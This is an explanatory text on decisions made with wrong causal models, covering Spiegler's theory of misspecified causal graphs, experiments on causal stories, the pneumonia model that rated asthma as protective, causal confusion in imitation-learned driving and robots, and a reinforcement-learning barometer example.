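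Someone who takes the supplement in every period has no records of skipping it, so they can't estimate what skipping does. Spiegler's 2014 working paper therefore refines the definition by having the agent occasionally take each action by mistake, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Suppose the supplement costs 0.2. The person skips it only in rare lapses, and whenever a lapse coincides with illness, the symptom returns. These few records keep the perceived benefit at 0.25, so the person keeps taking it. Ambuehl and colleagues write that a constant user would conclude that the supplement doesn't work, but in this version the user concludes only that it works half as well as it first seemed to.

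Feedback can also entrench a mistake. Suppose a different supplement gives healthy people a glow but has no visible effect on ill people, and a person believes that the glow protects against illness. The same steps as before give a perceived benefit of 0.5 / (2 − q), which rises with use from 0.25 to 0.5. At a price of 0.3, the perceived benefit is too small to persuade someone who has never taken the supplement to start, but large enough to keep someone who always takes it from stopping. Two people with the same body and the same wrong graph could therefore disagree indefinitely about whether the supplement is worth taking, even though both have accurate records.

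The working paper also applies the idea to a government. High public debt arises when the government spends freely and growth is low, but the government thinks that debt causes low growth. Austerity is like the first supplement because it removes the symptom (debt) without affecting growth. If growth is high half the time, a government that practises austerity with frequency q believes that austerity raises the chance of high growth by 0.5 / (1 + q), which is the same formula as the dieter's.

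The feedback vanishes if the true graph meets a condition that Spiegler states. For any variable that the agent does not regard as a direct effect of the action, the action must carry no further information about that variable once the causes the agent recognises for it are known. The dieter recognises only the symptom as a cause of the disease. The condition fails because, in symptom-free periods, the person is ill half the time on the supplement and never ill off it. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, Carbajal and Nachbar (2025) proved that feedback is the normal case whenever the condition fails. The exceptions have measure zero, so true probabilities picked at random would practically never produce one. The theorem doesn't establish the size of the feedback, and the feedback may often be too weak to matter.

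### When a wrong graph does no harm

Spiegler also found an exact test for whether an agent with a wrong graph will still forecast correctly. The test looks at the set containing the intervention variable and every outcome the agent cares about. The forecasts are right for all possible data if, in some graph that is Markov equivalent to the agent's, every pair of variables in this set is linked and no arrow enters the set from outside. Such a set is called an ancestral clique. If no equivalent graph meets both conditions, some data will mislead the agent.

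Suppose the dieter had never heard of the symptom and used the graph supplement → disease. The dieter would compare illness with and without the supplement, find 50 percent in both cases and stop buying it, so knowing about the symptom makes the dieter worse off. The shorter graph lacks a variable and contains a spurious link, yet it passes the test because its only variables are the two on the list, and they are linked. The longer chain fails because it has no direct link between the supplement and the disease, and equivalent graphs have the same links.

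The person could also keep the symptom in the graph and add an arrow from supplement to disease. All three variables would then be linked, and the graph would be equivalent to one in which the symptom is an effect of the other two. This agrees with the earlier finding that surplus links do little harm when data are plentiful. A person who disliked the symptom for its own sake could safely use the original chain, because it predicts the symptom correctly.

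The test applies only to an agent who observes nothing relevant before acting. The ministry's graph, training → work, would formally pass the test, but it misled the ministry because the people in its records knew how motivated they were when they decided whether to enrol.

### Wrong control variables

In *Behavioral Causal Inference*, Spiegler (2025) studies agents who do act on such knowledge. They estimate the effect of an action, which in fact has none, by adjusting for some other variables, known as controls. Different agents use different controls.

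In one example, parents wonder whether chess improves children's performance in maths. The children who like chess are exactly those who are good at maths, but playing makes no difference to their maths. Suppose that 20 children in 100 like chess, that being good at maths has a value of 1, and that forcing a child to play loses 0.5. If at first only the 20 play, all the players are good at maths and none of the others are. Parents who think chess caused this difference will make the other 80 play, which loses 40 units of value per 100 children.

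But once all the children play, playing is no longer evidence of ability. In equilibrium, parents make 20 of the 80 reluctant children play. Half of the 40 players are then good at maths, and the apparent benefit of chess is 0.5, which equals the cost. The total loss is 10 units instead of 40. In general, if a share γ of children like chess, the loss per child in equilibrium is at most γ(1 − γ), which never exceeds a quarter.

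Spiegler then considers the case where some parents adjust for more variables than others. If the sets of controls are nested, meaning that of any two parents, one adjusts for everything the other does and possibly more, the limit of γ(1 − γ) still holds. When nobody has a taste for the action itself, nesting removes the loss completely. Suppose some people adjust for age when they judge a useless health measure and others don't. Those who adjust see that it does nothing and ignore it at every age. Use of the measure therefore doesn't vary with age, so the people who don't adjust for age aren't misled.

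If the sets of variables that agents adjust for are not nested, the agents can sustain each other's mistakes. In Spiegler's example, firms hire either a financial or a technical analyst. Suppose there are 400 firms, 100 for each combination of good or bad finances and good or bad technology. A firm makes a profit of 1 only if both are good. A business move costs 0.6 and has no effect on profit. Half the firms of each kind have a financial analyst, who adjusts for finances alone and recommends the move when they are good. The other half have a technical analyst, who does the same with technology.

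A financial analyst looking at the 200 firms with good finances finds that 150 made the move and 100 of these were profitable. None of the 50 that did not make it was profitable. The move therefore seems to raise the chance of profit from zero to two thirds, which is worth more than its cost of 0.6. This pattern arises because, among these firms, those with good technology always make the move, while those without it do so only if they have a financial analyst. Technical analysts make the same mistake with the roles of finances and technology reversed. As a result, half of all firms pay 0.6 for a move that gains them nothing, an average loss of 0.3 across all firms.

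If the technical analysts stopped adjusting for anything, the two sets of controls would be nested and the equilibrium loss would fall to zero for both groups. An agent can therefore do harm by adding a control that is a real cause of the outcome. Equilibrium gives no protection in the worst case if the controls are not nested and there are no restrictions on how the variables are related. Spiegler suggests that nested controls are plausible where people agree on what matters but differ in their access to data. Controls that aren't nested are more likely where people get their information from separate social-media circles or from experts in different fields.

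### Testing the theory on people

In *Causal Narratives*, Kendall and Charles (2022) tested whether a false causal story can change how people act on data they can see in full. An enlarged version by Charles and Kendall (2025) pooled 1,527 online participants and added 103 in a laboratory. Participants saw a table of 16 equally likely cases, each with an action (blue or green), an outcome (on or off) and a symbol. The outcome was "on" in half the blue cases and half the green ones. A triangle appeared exactly when the action was blue and the outcome was on.

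Participants then chose how often to play blue. They earned a dollar if the outcome was on, minus a penalty that grew as their choice moved away from 50 percent. Since the colour didn't affect the outcome, 50 percent was the best choice. According to one story, the triangle appears only with blue, and the outcome is always on when it appears, so one should choose blue more often. This suggests the chain action → symbol → outcome. Someone who fits that chain to the table expects the outcome to be on in two thirds of blue cases and one third of green ones and, given those expectations, should play blue 75 percent of the time.

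The other story described how blue always goes with "off" when the triangle is absent, and recommended green to counteract this. It suggests a graph in which the action and the symbol both affect the outcome. This graph fails Spiegler's test differently from the chain. It does link the action to the outcome, but it also gives the outcome an outside cause that the agent wrongly treats as unrelated to the action. Someone who uses this graph should play blue between 22 and 41 percent of the time.

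The two stories moved choices in opposite directions, as predicted, but average choices after them differed by 18 percentage points, when the theory predicts a gap of at least 34. In the smaller 2022 experiment, average choices had been close to the predicted values. The chain story had an effect even when the table showed that blue did worse, succeeding in a third of cases compared with two thirds for green. In the 2022 version, giving people the plain statistics reduced the effect of the stories by only 20 to 30 percent.

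People also invented such stories without help. Charles and Kendall asked 201 participants to write advice for others. For the table with the triangle, 37 percent gave correct advice and 14.5 percent described the false chain, but only 2 percent described the other false graph. When symbol, action and outcome were all unrelated, almost none of the advice described the chain. The researchers then showed some of the advice to 401 new participants. Those who read a chain story written by an earlier participant chose blue more often than those who read correct advice.

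It's less clear that people reason from a graph as the theory assumes. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that every story ended with an instruction to choose one colour more often, and the instruction alone had similar effects. Charles and Kendall also showed participants the chain story with a table that lacked the pattern the story described. Even so, 47 percent of participants online and 27 percent in the laboratory moved towards the story's advice. Excluding these people hardly changed the main results, so obedience cannot fully explain them, but it was evidently common.

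These participants worked from fixed tables, so the experiment did not test personal equilibrium. Ambuehl and Huang (2025) tested it with a laboratory version of the dieter's dilemma in which participants' own choices produced the data. According to a summary by Ambuehl and colleagues, participants changed how often they took the useless action in the directions the theory predicts. For example, they took it more often when the experimenters altered the probabilities to raise the predicted frequency. But the changes were much smaller than predicted. In the same study, many participants judged even real effects to be only a quarter of their true size, so part of the shortfall may reflect a general tendency to underreact.

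The participants' beliefs were a more serious problem for the theory. Ambuehl and Huang proved that in the dieter's dilemma only the chain can make a useless action look effective. Anyone using the chain must think that the action would have no effect if something else held the symptom fixed. Participants' answers violated this restriction and the looser ones that apply to people who divide their belief among several graphs. The theory therefore predicts roughly the direction of people's errors but not the reasoning behind them.

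Ambuehl and Huang registered a new experiment in May 2026, with a target of 1,080 participants (*Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, 2026). Under their *Analysis Plan for “Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions”*, each person makes 80 choices in each condition, and the analysis uses only the last 30 and allows for random errors in choosing. For some participants the chain will be true, with numbers chosen so that fitting the chain to the data gives the same result as in the version where it is false. If people do fit the chain, they should behave identically in both versions.

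### Would a real person notice?

The dieter's records contain enough evidence to reject the graph. The illness rate is 50 percent in every row of the table. The symptom-free periods contradict the chain even more plainly, because during them the person was often ill when taking the supplement and never ill when not taking it. Ambuehl and colleagues call the agent in such models dogmatic for ignoring this kind of evidence.

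Spiegler replies that a causal model leads the agent to notice some correlations and not others, and that the direct comparison may be hard to make. The working paper describes an agent who fills gaps in its data by extrapolating from the variables it observes together. For example, one source might record supplements and blood readings, while another records blood readings and disease. Researchers who rely on a surrogate marker are in the same position.

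The experiments give each side some support. Participants in Charles and Kendall's study could have found the right answer by counting rows. Before hearing any story, however, only 25 percent of the online participants chose a figure close to 50 percent, compared with 45 percent of the laboratory participants, most of whom were graduate students. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) gave people several conflicting models to choose from and found that many readily rejected those that contradicted the data. People may be better at evaluating a model when they can compare it with others.

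Even people who notice the lack of a correlation may still believe in a causal link. In a typical experiment, 80 of 100 patients recover with a medicine and 16 of 20 recover without it. The rate is 80 percent in both groups, yet the average participant concludes that the medicine works. Ambuehl and colleagues cite work by Ng and co-authors (2026), whose participants assumed, without prompting, that the untreated patients had been less ill or had stronger immunity. They kept the arrow from medicine to recovery and invented a missing variable to explain why the data showed no effect.

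Other theorists have begun to model agents that can change their minds. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent that is unsure which causal model is true and revises its beliefs when its choices have results it can't explain. Ba, in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, asks which wrong models survive when people compare them with alternatives. Some survive even when people compare them with the correct model and have unlimited data. A simple wrong model that people firmly believe can be harder to dislodge than a complicated correct one.

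So the objection is weaker where the outcome takes years or someone else records it, and strongest where people see the action and the outcome together, often and soon. Even there, the comparison needs enough data. Suppose the dieter drops the symptom from the graph and compares ten periods on the supplement with ten periods off it. If the supplement has no effect, there is still a 13 percent chance that the periods on it will contain at least three fewer illnesses, enough to make it look worth its price. With a hundred periods of each kind, the chance of a false benefit that large per period is about one in 75,000.

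## Pneumonia and asthma: a risk model that left out the treatment

Like the records the dieter misread, hospital records reflect earlier choices, because they show how patients fared after doctors had decided how to treat them. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University trained computer models on such records to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Some of the models rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them intensively.

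### What the researchers built

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die in hospital. They included logistic regression (a standard statistical formula for risk), a neural network and a program that learns if-then rules. The data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The models could use 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained them on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352, about one in ten of whom died.

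Doctors wanted to find patients who were very unlikely to die, so the main test was what share of a model's predicted survivors died. When the models picked out roughly the safest 30 percent of patients, fewer than 1.5 percent of those patients died. The eight models' error rates were always within one percentage point of each other. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner in more detail. One version of it classed 35 percent of the test patients as low risk, and 1 percent of that group died.

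Every patient in the data had been in hospital, so the program had learned to predict deaths among inpatients, as Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged. To use such predictions to decide whom to send home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption, but they could not test it with these data.

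### How the pattern came to light

The papers from the 1990s don't mention the asthma pattern. Caruana, who had worked on the original project, described it later with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They report that the rule learner produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the records, which the paper explains by their treatment. They usually went straight to intensive care, and the care was effective enough to bring their risk below that of other patients. The paper gives no figures for this explanation. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

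The researchers noticed the rule because they could read it. They couldn't read the neural network, but it had trained on the same records and had almost certainly learned the same pattern. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody had found. They chose logistic regression instead, which also treated asthma as protective but let them change the weight by hand. The harm is therefore a prediction, and no patient is known to have died because of the network.

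Later work suggests the caution was justified. Caruana and colleagues trained a new, readable model on the same 14,199 patients and found that it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. They suspect these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. According to the abstract of Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old network had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease without anyone realising.

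Giving up the network reduced accuracy, though perhaps by less than the usual figures suggest. The standard measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Caruana and colleagues cite a gap of only about 0.02 between the network and logistic regression on the original data, but scores of 0.86 and 0.77 on a second set of patients. The larger gap comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), whose models predicted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. Its logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on 1,200 patients but 0.77 when trained on 1,601, so part of the gap may reflect a problem with that particular model.

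### The graph with and without treatment

For a patient with asthma, the models' predictions amounted to this graph:

asthma → death

With treatment included, there are two paths:

asthma → death

asthma → intensive care → death

Asthma directly raises the risk of death. It also makes intensive care more likely, which lowers the risk. The models learned the combined effect from the records.

Leaving out the treatment matters here because it is the mediator that the doctor is about to set. Omitting a mediator is often harmless, as with the job interviews in the training example. But if the doctor sends home everyone with a low predicted risk, asthma no longer leads to intensive care, and patients with asthma lose the protection that care gave them. The pneumonia researchers had recorded asthma, a common cause of treatment and death, but left out the treatment. This is almost the reverse of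 the error in the popular account of the nurses' study, in which the analysts had recorded the treatment but missed a common cause.

An invented example shows the size of the danger. Suppose that without intensive care, 20 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, as would 10 percent of those without asthma. Doctors send every patient with asthma to intensive care, which cuts their risk of death to 5 percent. They send no other pneumonia patients there.

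| | Risk without intensive care | Risk in the records | Risk if the model's low-risk patients go home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| No asthma | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5 percent risk of death for patients with asthma and 10 percent for the rest. If the hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8 percent, it sends home exactly the patients with asthma. Their risk returns to 20 percent, so 200 of every 1,000 die instead of 50.

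The pattern can appear even if doctors do not send every patient with asthma to intensive care. If they send a share s of these patients, regardless of how ill they are, the recorded risk for asthma patients is 20 − 15s percent. This is below the other patients' 10 percent when s is more than two thirds.

### Two questions about risk

A risk model can answer two different questions. One is how likely a patient is to die under present care, where doctors choose treatments as they always have. The other is how likely the patient is to die under a particular treatment. If T is the treatment, the first risk is an average over the treatments that such patients usually get:

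P(death | asthma) = Σ_t P(death | asthma, T = t) × P(T = t | asthma)

The second question is P(death | asthma, do(T = t)), which a doctor choosing between home and hospital needs to know for both options. In the invented example, the answer to the first question is 5 percent, and the answer to the second is 5 percent for intensive care and 20 percent for home.

Accuracy on the first question is no evidence of accuracy on the second. Suppose another hospital also sends all its patients with asthma to intensive care, but intensive care does nothing for them, and 5 percent die wherever they are treated. Its records will look exactly like those in the example, so a model trained on either set will have the same AUC and make the same predictions. Yet sending these patients home would quadruple their death rate at the original hospital and leave it unchanged at the other, and no test on past records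 can distinguish the two hospitals.

The right model therefore depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a 2022 talk, Caruana says that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer forecasting outcomes under present care can count asthma as protective, because patients with asthma do fare better under that care.

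The 2005 study shows how much this difference can matter. Its 2,287 patients included people treated at home. Of the 686 test patients, the neural network would have sent 394 home, while doctors had sent home 280. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome, or 1.3 percent of the network's group and 1.8 percent of the doctors' group. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a similar reduction in admissions across the United States could save about $1.5 billion a year, but stressed that the result was preliminary.

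But 132 of the network's 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and the calculation assumes they would have done equally well at home. The published counts imply that three of the five dire outcomes were among these 132. If home treatment had doubled their risk, the network's total would have been eight out of 394, or 2.0 percent, and its apparent advantage over the doctors would have disappeared.

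### When a harmful model still looks accurate

A hospital could catch the error in the asthma example by checking the model's accuracy after doctors start using it, but only after the extra deaths. With 1,000 asthma patients and 9,000 others, the AUC falls from 0.53 to 0.45, which is worse than guessing, because the patients the model rates as low-risk now die most often.

Other harmful models pass the check. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,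 so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

The AUC here measures how well the model ranks survivors above those who die. In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, so 20 more of them die within six months. Yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the model had predicted worse survival for fast tumours and the policy widened the gap. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning that its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on it.

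They prove when this happens in a simple setting, where patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. For a treatment that helps both kinds of patient, the results are:

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | AUC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | everyone | rises | harm |
| Those with a good outlook | no one | rises | benefit |
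| Those at high risk | everyone | falls | harm |
| Those at high risk | no one | falls | benefit |

One can't tell from a rise or fall in AUC whether a model is harmful without also knowing the old treatment policy. A hospital that judged models by their AUC would abandon the one in the last row, even though using it helps patients by preventing the deaths it predicts. The conditions don't include the model's accuracy on past records, so a highly accurate model can be as harmful as a poor one.

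Calibration is another common check. A model is calibrated if, for example, 10 percent of the patients it gives a 10 percent risk of death do die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Useful and harmful models should therefore both lose their calibration once doctors use them. The proof covers the same simple setting, and real treatment policies are rarely so uniform.

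Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prophecy worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers a scarce form of life support only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance, so they don't get life support, and they die. The hospital retrains the model on these deaths, and the prediction falls to 0 percent. The hospital's records then support its mistake. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

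### Possible remedies

The quickest repair is to edit the model by hand. Caruana and colleagues' readable model adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so an expert can delete or replace the score for asthma. But deleting it only makes the model score patients with asthma as if they didn't have it. In the invented example, the model would then predict a risk of 10 percent for them, still half their true risk at home. An expert could enter a higher figure, but would have to get it from outside the records.

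Editing also depends on someone noticing that a pattern is odd. If intensive care had cut the risk for patients with asthma from 20 percent to 12 percent instead of 5, the model would have rated asthma as slightly dangerous. No doctor would have objected, but the model would still have badly understated the risk of sending these patients home. Even if asthma is deleted from the data, a retrained model could learn part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing.

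To help choose between treatments, a model needs data on which treatment each patient received, and it has to use that data to compare them. The 2005 study recorded whether each patient was treated at home or in hospital, but its best neural network used this as an extra prediction target during training. That helped the network forecast dire outcomes but did not let it compare home and hospital care.

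Prediction under intervention does make that comparison, by estimating each patient's risk under each treatment and adjusting for the common causes of treatment and outcome. The records must include similar patients who received each treatment. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the records contain no evidence of how they would do at home. Balcarcel and colleagues favour the approach, ideally with data from randomised trials. They warn that with ordinary records it relies on strong assumptions about unmeasured common causes, as the hormone studies did. Here the most likely unmeasured cause is how ill each patient was.

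A trial can test the decision rule without those assumptions. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to randomise patients between home and hospital, since some severely ill people would be sent home. They proposed instead to randomise which doctors could consult the model, then compare their patients' outcomes. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues also call this the best test. Balcarcel and colleagues say that such a trial is expensive and causes a delay of several years, during which the model may go out of date.

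Cooper and colleagues' 2005 study cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a model's predictions of mortality reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. This supports the original assumption for low-risk patients as a group, but a trial of that size could easily miss harm to a small subgroup. Suppose 5 percent of patients had asthma, and a rule raised their risk of death from 5 to 20 percent while everyone else's stayed at 10 percent. The overall death rate would rise only from 9.75 to 10.5 percent. With about 870 patients in each half of the trial, chance alone often produces a difference that large, so investigators would need a much larger trial that counted deaths among patients with asthma separately to detect the harm.

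## Imitating drivers: a machine learns the wrong cause

The pneumonia models only predicted what would happen to patients, but in imitation learning a machine is trained on recordings of an expert and then does the expert's job. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a neural network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see, then acts on its predictions. Engineers use it for cars and robots because it is easy to set up and needs little trial and error.

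*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of two networks that learn to drive from the same video. The video shows the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network sees the whole picture, and the other sees it with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's braking well on the recordings, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

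The true graph is

pedestrian → brake → light

and the network acts on

light → brake

The network has reversed the link from braking to the brake light and lost the link from the hazard to braking. The light predicts braking because braking lasts, so a driver who was braking a moment ago usually still is. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause that turns on the light and makes the driver brake. But once the network is driving, its own actions set the light. It therefore needs to know what a good driver would do if someone else switched the light on or off, and a good driver would ignore it.

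### Why the recordings hide the error

Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, and the driver brakes in ten stretches of ten moments each. The light is on whenever the driver was braking one moment earlier. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on misses the first moment of each stretch and brakes for one moment too long at the end. It makes 20 mistakes, so it is 98 percent accurate. A network that detects pedestrians but misclassifies 3 percent of the images makes 30 mistakes. The first network also scores higher on new recordings of the same driver, because the driver's habits still connect the light to the brake.

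When the networks drive, the ranking reverses. The car starts with the brake and the light off, so the first network doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the network never brakes. It gets all 100 braking moments wrong, while the second network still makes about 30 mistakes. The extra information made the first network worse because the light was a better predictor of braking only while a human was driving.

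### The experiments

To test this, de Haan and colleagues used five standard tasks: MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, they showed the network the expert's previous action, either as an extra number among the inputs or as a small symbol on the game screen. In the other version, the extra number was random noise, or the screen had no symbol. The networks in both versions had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations.

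All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. But those that were given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others' scores in the task itself or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the symbol predicted the expert's actions better than the one without it, but played worse.

The same pattern appears in a result by Wang and co-authors that de Haan and colleagues reproduce. Two networks learned to drive in a realistic simulation based on a video game, and one of them also saw the car's past positions:

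| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, would have worsened its predictions on new recordings too. But the table doesn't show which cue caused the network's errors, because past positions reveal both the car's speed and the driver's earlier actions.

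### Choosing among a billion graphs

The remedy proposed by de Haan and colleagues treats the choice of inputs as a choice of causal graph. Each of n inputs either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. The method has four steps:

1. If the inputs are images, compress each one into a few dozen numbers that vary as independently as possible.
2. Train one network for all the graphs. For each example, draw a random list of n zeros and ones, blank out the inputs marked zero, and show the network the list. The network learns to imitate the expert with whichever inputs remain.
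3. Draw a graph, let the network perform the task once with that graph's inputs, and record the score. Fit a formula that predicts the score by adding up a weight for each input, and favour graphs with high predicted scores in later draws.
4. After a fixed number of trials, keep the graph that the formula rates highest.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion graphs, but the formula has only 30 weights and a constant to estimate. It needs so few because it assumes that each input helps or hurts by the same amount whatever the other inputs are.

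A second version uses the expert's answers instead of scores. It finds the situations where the candidate graphs lead to the most different actions, has the expert say what they would do there, and keeps the graph that best matches the answers. For the car, a useful question would be what to do when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off.

On MountainCar and Hopper, both versions found the true causes. After tens of attempts, the version with trials scored close to a network that never saw the previous action. A rival method, which trains the imitator until its whole runs resemble the expert's, needed about 1,500 attempts on Hopper. In the games, trials closed the gap on Pong and UpNDown and narrowed it on Enduro, but asking the expert didn't help. The method also depends on the first step. Scrambling MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed causes with the previous action lowered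 the score from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with expert answers.

The recordings alone were not enough to identify the graph. A standard test measures how much information an input still carries about the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. In MountainCar, the two real causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the irrelevant previous action carried 0.027. The car's position follows from where it was and what the driver did a moment before, so it adds almost no information, even though the expert relies on it.

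*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these experiments used simplified tasks with a misleading input added on purpose. It offers a method that needs only recordings, for the common case in which the misleading input is known to be the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) finds misleading inputs by varying the task's starting state, and proves that, under certain assumptions, its method never discards a true cause.

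### Cars and robots in 2025 and 2026

Causal confusion is still a problem in self-driving research. Researchers can test a driving network open-loop, by comparing its planned path with a recorded driver's, or closed-loop, by letting it drive in a simulation where its actions affect what happens next. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, call causal confusion the most significant cause of poor closed-loop driving.

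The misleading cue is now often the car's own speed and recent motion. According to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), Li and co-authors found that removing the camera input hardly changed open-loop scores on a popular dataset. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a newer model that reasons in words about what it sees. In unusual scenes such as roadworks, hiding the car's past motion changed the model's planned speed about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras. Some of this reliance is legitimate, since any plan must start from the current speed. The cameras also mattered much more for steering.

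*DriveMLP* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison. When networks learned by copying recorded drivers, adding information about the car's own state lowered the closed-loop score from 54.90 to 53.64 for a small network and from 61.25 to 54.76 for a larger one. When the small network learned by driving in simulation, the information raised its score from 78.79 to 90.38. The information is therefore useful, and the harm comes from learning to use it from recordings.

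Newer benchmarks make the shortcut less rewarding. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes one, NAVSIM, that removes scenes a car could handle by keeping its speed and scores the rest in a short simulation. Huang and colleagues instead change the training, teaching the network to follow lane centres and avoid the predicted paths of other vehicles, with the recorded driver used mainly as a supplement. Their system completed 48.64 percent of the routes in a demanding closed-loop test, better than earlier systems.

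Practice in simulation also helps, though perhaps not yet with braking. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that five rounds of practice raised the score of a driving model called openpilot by 0.142, mostly in the first two rounds. The improvement was in steering. Braking still depended on the original model's estimate of the vehicle ahead and a rule for using that estimate, and the researchers did not test whether practice could teach braking.

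Robots have similar trouble with memory. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, gave robot arms four tasks that require memory, such as putting exactly two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl. Robots that saw only the present succeeded 14.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.8 percent for robots that also saw past images. Some of the robots that saw past images went through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as though replaying a demonstration.

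Mark and colleagues blame a lack of varied data. Experts rarely fumble, so a robot that fumbles soon has a history unlike any in its training. Showing the robot only a few key moments that a separate AI model picked out raised average success to 53.6 percent. On one task, robots with the full history caught up once they had enough demonstrations. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the false cue was a background colour that tended to appear with one way of pulling a book from a shelf. Rebalancing the demonstrations to weaken that correlation gave 84 percent success.

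### The dog and the barometer

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) shows that a program can make this kind of error even in reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards for its own actions. Data on the results of those actions should make the error less likely, but don't always prevent it.

In his example, a dog in Scotland decides when to go for a walk and whether to wear a coat. Air pressure, which the dog can't observe, is high or low with equal probability at each step. High pressure brings sun 90 percent of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90 percent of the time. A barometer in the house shows the pressure correctly 90 percent of the time, but it has a button that sets the reading to high. The dog earns 8 for a walk in the sun without a coat and 4 for a walk in the rain with one. It loses 8 for walking in the wrong clothing and 1 for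 waiting or pressing the button.

After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so a walk without a coat is worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 on average. After a press, the chance of sun is 0.5 and the same walk is worth nothing. The best policy is to wait for a genuine high reading. Its value V satisfies

V = 0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × (V − 1)

which gives V = 4.12. Pressing the button whenever the reading is low gives 0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 2.06, half as much.

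Ashton trained two standard algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each. A2C is on-policy, meaning that it learns only about the policy it is currently following. It learned to wait in all ten runs and earned 4.15 on average. DQN is off-policy, meaning that it tries to learn the best policy from stored experience, whatever policy produced it. It learned to press the button in all ten runs and earned 2.05. DQN didn't make this mistake when the pressure was visible.

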